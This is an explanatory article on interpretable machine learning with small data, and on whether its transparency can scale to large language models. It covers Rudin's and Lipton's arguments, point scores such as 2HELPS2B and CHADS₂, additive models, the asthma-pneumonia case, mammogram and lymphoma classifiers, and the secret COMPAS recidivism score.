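# Interpretable machine learning on small data, and whether its transparency can scale to large systems

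## What interpretable small-data models are and why scale is in question

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models that a person can read and follow. A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into a prediction, and a computer works out its details from past cases. In some models those details fit on a page, as a handful of points to add up, a short list of if-then rules, a few plotted curves or an equation. Doctors, courts and engineers use models like these, usually fitted to tables with at most tens of thousands of cases. The AI systems that write software and prove theorems consist of billions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can read like a page. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy, if any, the small models give up, and about whether large systems could ever be comparably transparent.

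### Interpretable models and explanations of black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, usually cited by its 2019 journal version), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained. The constraint makes the model useful to someone or consistent with what people already know about the subject, for instance that a certain risk can only rise with age. Rudin holds that no single definition can serve every field. Keeping a model short helps with a table of blood tests but not with photographs, where a model that looked at only six pixels would be worthless.

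Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the idea as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \; + \; C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model from some family $\mathcal{F}$, $z_i$ is one of the $n$ past cases, and the loss measures how badly the model does on that case. The constant $C$ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. If the loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong, the penalty counts the model's terms, and $C$ is 0.01, then an extra term is justified only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The builder can also impose hard limits, such as a maximum of five terms.

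A black box is a model that people cannot understand, either because its formula is too complicated or because its owner keeps the formula secret. Many researchers keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its predictions that a separate method produces after training. One such method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour near a single case. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction into a contribution from each input.

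Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Matching a model's predictions also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which means matching what the model computes. For example, if a lender's secret model used only income, a rule based on postcode might reproduce most of its decisions. A rejected applicant would then be told that their postcode mattered when it didn't. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that post-hoc explanations can still convey useful information without showing how a model works, and without reducing its accuracy, but he warns that people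 may end up tuning them to be plausible rather than true.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton's paper also distinguished three things researchers might mean by a transparent model, and the field still uses this distinction. He had found researchers calling models "interpretable" without specifying what they meant.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will fall during their stay. Its score asks five yes-or-no questions. A fall in the past year counts 2 points. Confusion on admission, difficulty standing up, use of sleeping pills and poor eyesight count 1 point each. The total $T$ converts to a risk by the formula $1/(1+e^{4-T})$, which a nurse can keep on a card:

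| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a fall | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The whole model is six numbers: the five point values and the 4 in the formula.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the entire calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. A patient who fell last year and takes sleeping pills has 3 points and a 27% risk, which a person can check in a few seconds.

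The score also has *decomposability*, meaning that each part makes sense by itself. Every question is in plain language, and each point multiplies the odds of a fall by about 2.7. Lipton cautions against reading too much into such parts, because the weight on one input depends on which other inputs the model contains. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since people in those groups may be more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall ill.

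*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that produced the numbers. A computer could try all 1,771,561 combinations of whole numbers from −5 to 5 in the six places and keep the one that best fits the past cases. Anyone who repeats the search will get the same result, ties aside, and can be sure that no other combination in that range fits better. Training an ordinary linear model provably reaches a unique solution. Lipton noted that no comparable guarantee covers the training of deep neural networks.

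Later writers use this last term more loosely. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, applies it to how a finished model produces its output, such as by finding the most similar past case and copying its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable methods, uses it in much the same way. The difference matters for large networks because anyone who has a copy of one can inspect every multiplication it performs. By the looser usage, the network might therefore count as transparent, even though its training still lacks Lipton's guarantee.

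The fall score suggests that a simulatable model may not be transparent in both of the other senses, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), another survey, treats the senses as nested, so that simulatability guarantees the other two. If anonymous codes replaced the score's questions, a nurse could still add up the points without knowing what the codes meant. Size is a separate problem, because nobody could hold a score with 5,000 questions in mind, even if each question made sense. For this reason Lipton denies that linear models, rules or decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions) are inherently interpretable, since a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The 2026 benchmark accordingly caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

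There is still no agreed test for whether a model is interpretable. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) criticize the field for relying on either metrics or intuition. Their criterion is whether a model can be broken into parts, each part explained, and the explanations combined into an account of the whole. A large regression (a weighted sum of inputs) can fail this test while a sparse neural network passes. They also distinguish a model that can be explained from one for which someone has supplied and verified an explanation, and they provide an explanation for PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model in clinical use in New Zealand.

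### Small data and how to judge a model fitted to it

Small data has no official boundary, but the tables discussed here have tens to tens of thousands of cases, with named measurements for each. Their size matters because a finite set of cases contains coincidences as well as real patterns. Suppose that 3 of 40 patients fell and that all three happened to arrive on a Tuesday. A flexible model with access to the admission date can overfit, meaning that it treats the Tuesday coincidence as a pattern, fits the 40 cases perfectly and does badly on the next 40. The five-question score cannot make that mistake because it does not include the day of admission. But its fixed form also makes it less accurate when the real relationship is more complicated. For example, if sleeping pills were dangerous only for confused patients, a plain sum of points could not express that.

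*Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), a systematic review, uses a statistical rule of thumb for how much data a model needs. The rule counts "events", the cases in which the outcome occurred. A regression should have more than 10 events for every input variable, and a more flexible method more than 20. To predict patient falls from five inputs, a hospital would therefore need records of more than 50 falls for a regression or more than 100 for a flexible method. If 5% of patients fall, that means more than 1,000 or 2,000 patients respectively, and many medical tables are smaller than that.

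A model can fit its training cases too well, so researchers judge it on held-out data, meaning cases not used to fit it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal validation, which uses other cases from the same population, from external validation, which uses patients from another place, period or setting. External validation is closer to what happens when a hospital adopts a model that someone else built.

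Two properties then need checking. The first is whether the model ranks people correctly. This is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher risk than a random negative one. Suppose two patients fell, with scores of 4 and 2, and three did not, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. There are six ways to pair a patient who fell with one who did not, and the patient who fell has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC also depends on which cases are in the sample. Rudin and colleagues mention a model for selecting embryos in fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases.

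The other property is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If the model predicts a 20% risk of falling for a group of patients, about a fifth of them should fall. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the risks. Dividing every prediction by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make high-risk patients appear safe.

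Van Calster and colleagues show that a model can rank patients well but misestimate their risks. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients. In a later group of 894 women, it reached a high AUC of 0.91, but 434 of the women had cancer, 23% more than the model predicted. It underestimated risk across nearly the whole range of predictions. A simple adjustment brought the predicted risks closer to the observed rates without changing the order of the patients or the AUC.

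A model can also be miscalibrated in how widely its predicted risks are spread. Overfitted models tend to give risks too close to 0% for some people and too close to 100% for others. Analysts detect this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread is right. A slope below 1 suggests overfitting, according to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models. ADNEX's risks were too low, but its slope of 0.93 shows that their spread was about right.

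Many published models have no reported measure of calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models had a reported measure of ranking but only 36% had one of calibration. Comparing simple and complex models by AUC alone therefore leaves out calibration, which a doctor needs to know about.

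### From six numbers to trillions

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds them up, and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. This process also produces the intermediate patterns the network uses, which no programmer chooses or names. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Most are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on the most relevant parts of the earlier text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first train such a model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, then refine it with further examples and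 with rewards for good answers. The experts write that the resulting model's inner workings "remain poorly understood".

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese language model whose weights anyone can download, is far larger than the fall score. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, with 104 billion active for each token. A person reading one weight per second would need about 89,000 years to read them all, and about 3,300 years to read those used for a single token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model's successor, released in October 2026, in the same size class. Both models' weights are public, so the models are black boxes purely because of their complexity. A single weight in a network also usually can't be matched to a specific question, unlike a point in the fall score, which belongs to a question about eyesight or sleeping pills.

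### Rudin's thesis and two separate questions

Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that this usually sacrifices little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, named measurements, partly because many different models often perform about equally well on such data, and some of them are simple. She wrote that in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. This is one researcher's experience, though a broad one, and critics dispute how widely her argument applies.

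Rudin and colleagues limited the thesis from the start, exempting decisions that a person can easily check afterwards and low-stakes uses such as advertising. They also do not promise that people will trust a model once they can read it, since reading it can give them good reasons not to. But in a 2023 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, Rudin said that ChatGPT had changed her mind about low-stakes uses, because language and image generators that nobody understands are harder to control and so more likely to help spread misinformation.

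The argument from small-data models to large systems joins two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether interpretable models suffice for narrow decisions, which have a single outcome to predict and a fixed table of inputs. Researchers can answer it by fitting interpretable and black-box models to the same cases and comparing their errors on held-out data. The second is whether the transparency of such models can survive in general systems, which accept almost any text and perform thousands of different tasks. Interpretable models usually succeed on narrow decisions because the inputs are named measurements and many models predict the single outcome equally well. Those are features of tabular problems, so success there does not show that general systems can be transparent. Likewise, if transparency proved impossible in a language model, a hospital would still have as much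 reason to prefer a readable score for predicting patients' falls.

The word "interpretable" makes it easy to confuse models whose full calculations a person can understand with models that people understand only in part. Rudin and colleagues distinguish between them. They argue that image-recognition networks can gain interpretability without losing accuracy, but people understand these networks only in part. Lipton warned in 2016 that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match human abilities on complex tasks.

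Some researchers now try to build interpretability into language models from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the weakness of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which rewards only prediction and does not push a network to route its predictions through anything a person could read. Changing the training might do that. It could not restore simulatability, because nobody can work through billions of multiplications by hand, but a large system might still keep decomposability, which means that its parts have meanings people can check.

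## Point scores and additive models in medicine

Doctors used readable models long before machine learning. The Apgar score, which rates the condition of newborn babies, dates from 1952. Another score, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older count 1 point each, and a previous stroke or mini-stroke counts 2. A total of 0 means a stroke risk of 1.9%, and 6 means 18.2%.

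A panel of experts chose the items and points in CHADS₂. Other scores came from regressions, with the weights rounded to whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2016) argued in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that when such a score performs badly, nobody can tell whether the cause is the rounding and guesswork or the requirement that the score be short. They used an algorithm to choose the items and points together.

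### Learning the points from data

Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the scoring system that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) \; + \; C \cdot (\text{number of items})$$

Here $s_i$ is the total for case $i$, including a fixed constant, and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it didn't. The formula $1/(1+e^{-s_i})$ converts the total to a risk. All points must be whole numbers within a range the builder sets, such as −5 to 5.

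The first term is the logistic loss, which is larger when the model gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 27% risk of a seizure. If the patient has one, the loss is 1.31, and if not, it is 0.31. If the model had predicted 2% and the patient had a seizure, the loss would be 3.91. Because confident mistakes are penalized so heavily, minimizing this loss favors good calibration as well as good ranking.

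The whole-number requirement makes the search difficult. There are more than 8 trillion ways to pick six items from 24 candidates and give each a nonzero whole number of points from −10 to 10. RiskSLIM eliminates most of these without trying them. It approximates the curved loss with straight lines that touch it from below, which quickly gives a lower limit on the loss of every score in a group. If that limit is higher than the loss of the best score found so far, the program discards the group. Otherwise it divides the group and repeats. When no remaining group could contain a better score, the program has proved that its answer is the best within the builder's limits.

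Ustun and Rudin call this proof a certificate of optimality. If the best possible six-item score is poor, a hospital knows it must allow more items or measure something else. The certificate covers only the cases used for fitting, so the score could still do badly on future patients.

RiskSLIM slows down sharply as the number of candidate items grows. A common shortcut is to fit a regression with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and then round the rest. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this can go wrong, with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 that the penalty has already made too small. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest item counts no more than the third, and the last three are dropped.

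Multiplying the weights before rounding preserves more of the differences. With a multiplier of 3, the first three weights become 4.35, 2.61 and 2.49, which round to 4, 3 and 2. The conversion to a risk then divides the total by 3, so the user still sees only whole numbers. FasterRisk applies this idea in three steps:

1. It builds a model with decimal weights one item at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage.
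2. It collects other models that use different items but fit nearly as well.
3. It tries 20 multipliers on each model and rounds the weights one by one, choosing the direction that adds least to the loss.

This takes minutes on a laptop, but it doesn't prove that the resulting score is optimal. The first step assumes that one of the best five-item models contains one of the best four-item models, which may not be true. Liu and colleagues prove a limit only on how much rounding increases the loss.

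FasterRisk also gives doctors a choice of scores. It produced two five-item scores for the chance that a breast lesion was malignant, using records of patients who had biopsies. Both add 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiky margin and 3 for an age of 60 or over, and both subtract 5 for a well-defined margin. They differ in the fifth item: one subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, and the other adds 1 for an age of 45 or over. Their AUCs on held-out patients were 0.853 and 0.859, so a doctor could reasonably choose between them on medical grounds. Each point multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.4 in both scores, compared with 2.7 in the fall score described earlier, because FasterRisk's multiplier spreads the evidence over more points.

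### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward sign. The only way to detect these is an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous monitoring is expensive and needs specialists to read the recordings, so hospitals want to know which patients need it. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a score for this purpose. Its name, 2HELPS2B, is a reminder of its six items:

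| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated spikes or sharp waves of the kind seen in epilepsy | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, meaning extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
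| S | A previous seizure, including a recent suspected one | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may themselves be short seizures | 2 |

Suppose a patient with bleeding in the brain has recently had a twitching arm, and the EEG shows repeating discharges on one side. The twitching counts as a suspected seizure and adds 1 point for S, and the discharges add 1 point for L, for a total of 2. The formula $1/(1+e^{3-T})$, where $T$ is the total, gives a risk of $1/(1+e)$, or 27%. If the EEG also showed brief rhythmic discharges, the total would be 4 and the risk 73%. The formula reproduces all the published risks to within rounding.

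Struck and colleagues fitted the score to 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three hospitals. The hospitals had entered the data as they treated the patients, and the researchers built the model afterwards. Seizures occurred in 719 recordings, or about 30 for each of the 24 candidate variables, well above the rule-of-thumb minimum of 10 or 20. To test the method, the researchers split the data into five parts, fitted a model to four and checked it on the fifth, then repeated this with each part held out in turn.

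The RiskSLIM score had an AUC of 0.819 and an average calibration error of 2.7%. A conventional regression under the same limits on items and points ranked patients about as well, with an AUC of 0.821, but its calibration error was 8.9%. RiskSLIM's main advantage was therefore in calibration, which AUC does not measure. A regression without those limits used 21 variables with decimal weights and did better on both measures, with an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%. Keeping the score simple enough to add up by hand therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.02.

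*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) reported the first test on new patients, a retrospective study of existing records from 2,111 patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.804. The calibration error rose to 4.0%, still below the 5% limit that the researchers considered necessary for reliable clinical use. The table compares the predicted risks with observed seizure rates (the last figure for 2020 also includes patients with more than 5 points).

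| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Observed, 2017 study | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Observed, 2020 study | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The agreement is good but not perfect. In both studies about a third of patients with 2 points had seizures, rather than the predicted 27%, so the patient with the twitching arm was probably at higher risk than predicted. Only 38 recordings in the 2017 study scored 5 or 6, and none scored 7, so there is little evidence for the top of the scale.

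The 2020 study also tested whether doctors could calculate the score after one hour of EEG and use it to decide how long to continue. Among patients without a seizure in that hour, 3.1% of those with 0 points later had one, compared with 12.0% of those with 1 point and 26.6% of those with 2 or more. The researchers recommended stopping after the first hour for a score of 0, monitoring for 12 hours in total for a score of 1, and at least 24 hours for anything higher. These durations keep the chance of missing a seizure within 72 hours below 5%. Doctors still have to decide how much risk to accept. Keeping that chance below 2%, for example, would require 29 hours of monitoring instead of 12 for a patient with 1 point.

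The study included only patients whose doctors had ordered prolonged EEG monitoring, so the observed rates may not apply to everyone who might be at risk. It also counted any finding missing from a patient's records as absent. A retrospective test cannot show what happens when doctors act on a score.

### The score's effect on monitoring

The largest reported effect comes from Kingery's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a press release from Duke University, where Rudin works. After the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital had used the score for a year, monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6%. This allowed the hospitals to monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved a combined $6.1 million. The release does not give the number of patients or explain how the researchers made the comparison, so other changes at the two hospitals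 might account for part of the reduction. It also gives no figures on deaths to support the claim in its title that the score is saving lives.

A smaller but more detailed study found a much weaker effect. In January 2025 the University of Texas Medical Branch added the score and its recommended monitoring time to EEG reports at three campuses. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 patients from the two months before the change with 101 from the four months after it. The study had no control group. The table shows the average hours of monitoring for patients with 2 points or fewer, who were 45 of the 51 patients before the change and all 101 after it.

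| Total points | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues report that monitoring fell by 22.5%, short of their 30% target. That figure matches the drop from December's average of 28 hours to February's 21.7, the lowest of the four later months. Over all the patients in the table, the average fell by 15%, from 26.6 hours to 22.6. The reduction was larger at each score (27% for patients with 0 points, 20% for those with 1 and 16% for those with 2), but the second group contained more patients with 2 points, which made the overall reduction look smaller.

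Doctors did not follow the recommendations closely. Patients with 0 points had more than 16 hours of monitoring, although the recommended time was one hour. If doctors had followed the recommended times exactly, the second group would have averaged about 15 hours. The disagreement was sometimes reasonable. Many of the longest recordings were of cardiac arrest patients, whose doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chances of recovery. The 2020 validation study had excluded these patients.

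The evidence on safety is reassuring but incomplete. All 18 patients who had seizures during monitoring in the later period scored above 2 in the first hour, so the score would not have led doctors to stop monitoring any of them early. Patients with lower scores had no visible seizures during the rest of their stay. But many seizures are invisible without an EEG, and doctors could not have detected those after removing the electrodes. A randomized trial would be needed to find out whether shorter monitoring harms patients.

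### Additive models

A scoring system changes in steps. In the second breast-lesion score, a woman of 44 gets no points for her age, a woman of 45 gets 1 and a woman of 60 gets 4. That is a crude curve of risk against age. An additive model replaces these steps with a curve fitted to the data, and does the same for every other input:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

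Here $p$ is the predicted risk, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, the same scale that the points in 2HELPS2B use. Suppose the constant is −3, a patient's age contributes 0.8 and their blood pressure contributes 0.2. The sum is −2, which converts to a risk of 12%. Anyone can read each input's contribution from its curve at the patient's value.

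The last sum contains the pairwise terms, which cover cases where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, if sleeping pills are dangerous only for confused patients, a pairwise term can raise the predicted risk just for confused patients who take them. A person can inspect such a term as a small table or a coloured grid. The formula stops at pairs because a term with three or more inputs is hard to draw, so the model cannot represent an effect that needs three inputs at once.

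Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released in 2019 as part of the *InterpretML* software package, fit these curves one input at a time. All the curves start flat. The program takes the first input, say age, and fits a tiny decision tree that uses only age to predict the errors the model is still making. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve, then moves on to the next input. It cycles through all the inputs thousands of times. The steps are small so that the age curve does not absorb the effect of a related input just because age comes first. Because each tree uses a single input, all the trees for age add up to one curve, and the user never has to look at the trees. The program then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs whose joint effect the separate curves miss, and adds terms for the strongest few.

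Rudin and colleagues recommend additive models for continuous measurements and large sets of medical records, and scoring systems where users need to memorize the model. An EBM with dozens of curves is decomposable, because a doctor can examine each curve separately, but it is not simulatable, because no doctor could add up its values mentally at the bedside. Lipton warns that a weight depends on the model's other inputs, and the same is true of a curve.

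### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of what these curves can reveal involves pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate program that learned if-then rules from the same data produced the disturbing rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

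Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that relied on it would have sent people with asthma home. The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients, because the networks had probably picked up the same pattern and nobody could check what else they had learned.

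Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model with pairwise terms, a forerunner of the EBM. Their data covered 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a black box that averages many decision trees. It also contained the asthma error, but this time the error was visible. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its "curve" is two values, and the value for patients with asthma lowered the predicted risk. Anyone who knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia could see that this was wrong.

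Because the model is a sum, experts can correct one term without retraining the others. Caruana and colleagues proposed that experts remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. In the example above, suppose an asthma term of −0.3 had reduced the patient's total from −2 to −2.3, and the risk from 12% to 9%. Setting the term to zero would restore the 12%, and changing it to +0.3 would give 15%. Deleting asthma from the data before fitting might not work as well, because related inputs, such as wheezing, could pick up part of the misleading effect.

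Both the black-box model and the readable models learned the false association, which came from the data. Interpretability let people find and fix the mistake, though it did not prevent it. The case is sometimes retold as a failure of black boxes alone. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, cites Caruana and colleagues as showing that a black-box risk model learned the association.

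The example does not show that the edited model would have made patients safer, because the study was retrospective and no hospital used the model to decide whom to admit. The records also contained little information about what would have happened to patients with asthma without intensive treatment, since nearly all of them had received it. Any replacement value for the asthma term therefore had to come from medical judgement. The doctors recognized this error because it contradicted something they already knew. They might not have noticed a misleading curve for a less familiar blood test, especially if its shape seemed plausible.

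### Mammograms and blood cells

The models described so far use at most a few dozen named measurements. A mammogram contains millions of pixels, none meaningful by itself, and a blood sample may yield measurements on tens of thousands of cells. Researchers have tried to make models of such data more readable by restricting one part of the calculation.

Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram. One part of it converts small areas of each X-ray image into lists of numbers, and later layers combine these into a risk in a way that nobody can follow. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2024) kept the first part and replaced the later layers with a simple comparison. The resulting model, also called AsymMirai, measures how much the numbers differ between matching places in the left and right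 breasts. It bases the risk on the largest local difference, which a radiologist can see marked on the image. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin described this asymmetry as a new imaging marker that can predict cancer years in advance.

The retrospective study covered 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. AsymMirai was less accurate than Mirai:

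| Prediction | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai's AUC was 0.05 lower than Mirai's, meaning it ranked about five fewer pairs of women correctly out of every 100. At least for this design, that counts against the claim by Rudin and colleagues that image-recognition networks can become interpretable without losing accuracy. The two models' risk scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's predictions. Mirai evidently uses other information too. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 for 183 patients in whom it highlighted the same tissue year after year, but this group was small and unusual.

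AsymMirai is also only partly readable. A radiologist can see where the two breasts differ most, but not what the network treats as a difference, because the numbers it compares come from Mirai's opaque first part. The study did not test whether radiologists made better decisions when they saw the highlighted areas, which would require a prospective study.

FlowXAI, which classifies cancers of the immune system's B cells, restricts more of the calculation. Its data come from flow cytometry. A laboratory mixes blood with fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins, or markers, on the surface of cells, and a machine measures the brightness of each cell. *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 19,493 blood samples from a laboratory in Munich. Each sample consisted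 of three tubes, and the machine measured 50,000 cells or other particles per tube.

FlowXAI works in three stages. First, it flags unusual samples and leaves them out of its training data. To find them, it divides a plot of the cells into nine tiles for every pair of markers and compares the share of cells in each tile with the typical share. Experts inspected 100 of the flagged samples and agreed that 96 had technical or biological problems that would hinder a diagnosis. Second, FlowXAI learns rules that pick out groups of cells by whether certain markers are above or below a threshold. It learns separate sets of rules for each tube and diagnostic question, and a decision tree combines their outputs. Third, it labels each diagnosis "confident", "probable" or "challenging", depending on how much the sets of rules agree.

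A doctor can trace a diagnosis back to particular groups of cells and the thresholds that define them. Nobody could apply the rules by hand to 150,000 measurements, so the system is decomposable rather than simulatable. Of the diagnoses the system labeled confident, 94% were correct, compared with 87% of those labeled probable and 80% of those labeled challenging.

The comparison with a neural network is less clear than the study's abstract suggests. Thrun and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which works well when some diagnoses are much rarer than others. A score of 0% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect. An earlier neural network had scored 83% on distinguishing the types of lymphoma. FlowXAI, trained on about 15,600 samples, averaged 81.8% on all its test samples. It reached 85.1% only after the researchers left out the 11% of samples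 that it labelled challenging. The neural network had no option to exclude difficult cases.

The same problem affects the result for small training sets. According to the abstract, FlowXAI needed about a hundredth as many training samples as the neural network, but the actual figure is about one thirty-sixth (512 samples against 18,274). With 512 samples, FlowXAI scored 87% on its confident diagnoses, but these made up only 49% of the test samples. It scored 62% on the probable diagnoses and 23% on the challenging ones. This could still be useful in a hospital where experts review every uncertain case, but it does not show that FlowXAI can match the neural network across all patients with so little data.

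Thrun and colleagues also tried FlowXAI on 638 samples from a laboratory in Marburg that used different antibodies. With 200 training samples, it was confident in 57% of typical test samples, and in those it distinguished lymphoma from healthy blood with 99% accuracy. FlowXAI had learned new rules from Marburg's own samples, so this tested whether the method works at another laboratory but didn't test a model already trained elsewhere. Both evaluations were retrospective. Thrun and colleagues call for a prospective study within hospitals' normal diagnostic work, which would have to establish whether doctors make fewer mistakes when they can see the rules behind a diagnosis.

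## Rule lists and risk scores in criminal justice

Courts and parole boards in the United States use scores to estimate the risk that a person will commit another crime (recidivism). Since the 1920s, most of these scores have been short tables of points, like those in medicine. Some scores are secret, which matters more in court than in a hospital because a defendant has a right to dispute the information behind a sentence.

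### COMPAS, a secret score

The best-known secret score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk assessment tools, describes its main version. That version uses answers to 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. It produces one score from 1 to 10 for general recidivism and another for violent recidivism. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

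Northpointe treats the formula that turns answers into COMPAS risk scores as a trade secret, but the formula may be fairly simple. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues write in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS collects many facts about a person's changeable circumstances but uses relatively few of them in the risk score. COMPAS may therefore be a black box only because Northpointe keeps the formula secret.

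Glenn Rodríguez had trouble correcting a mistake in such a score, as Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, reported in Washington Monthly in 2017. Rodríguez went to prison as a teenager for his part in an armed robbery that left a man dead. By July 2016 he had gone about ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. The employee who filled in his survey had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

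Rodríguez could see that the answer was wrong, but he couldn't calculate how much it had affected his score. He asked other prisoners to show him their results. One had the same answers as Rodríguez except on question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 when his answer to that question was changed from "yes" to "no". This convinced a prison official that Rodríguez's survey needed correcting, but nobody issued a new score. The board granted him parole in January 2017 with the high score still on file.

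With a published point score, Rodríguez could have worked out the effect of the mistake in a minute. But there were other problems besides secrecy. Question 19 asks for an employee's opinion, although the prison also had an official disciplinary record. The prison also did not correct the score after an official accepted that it was wrong.

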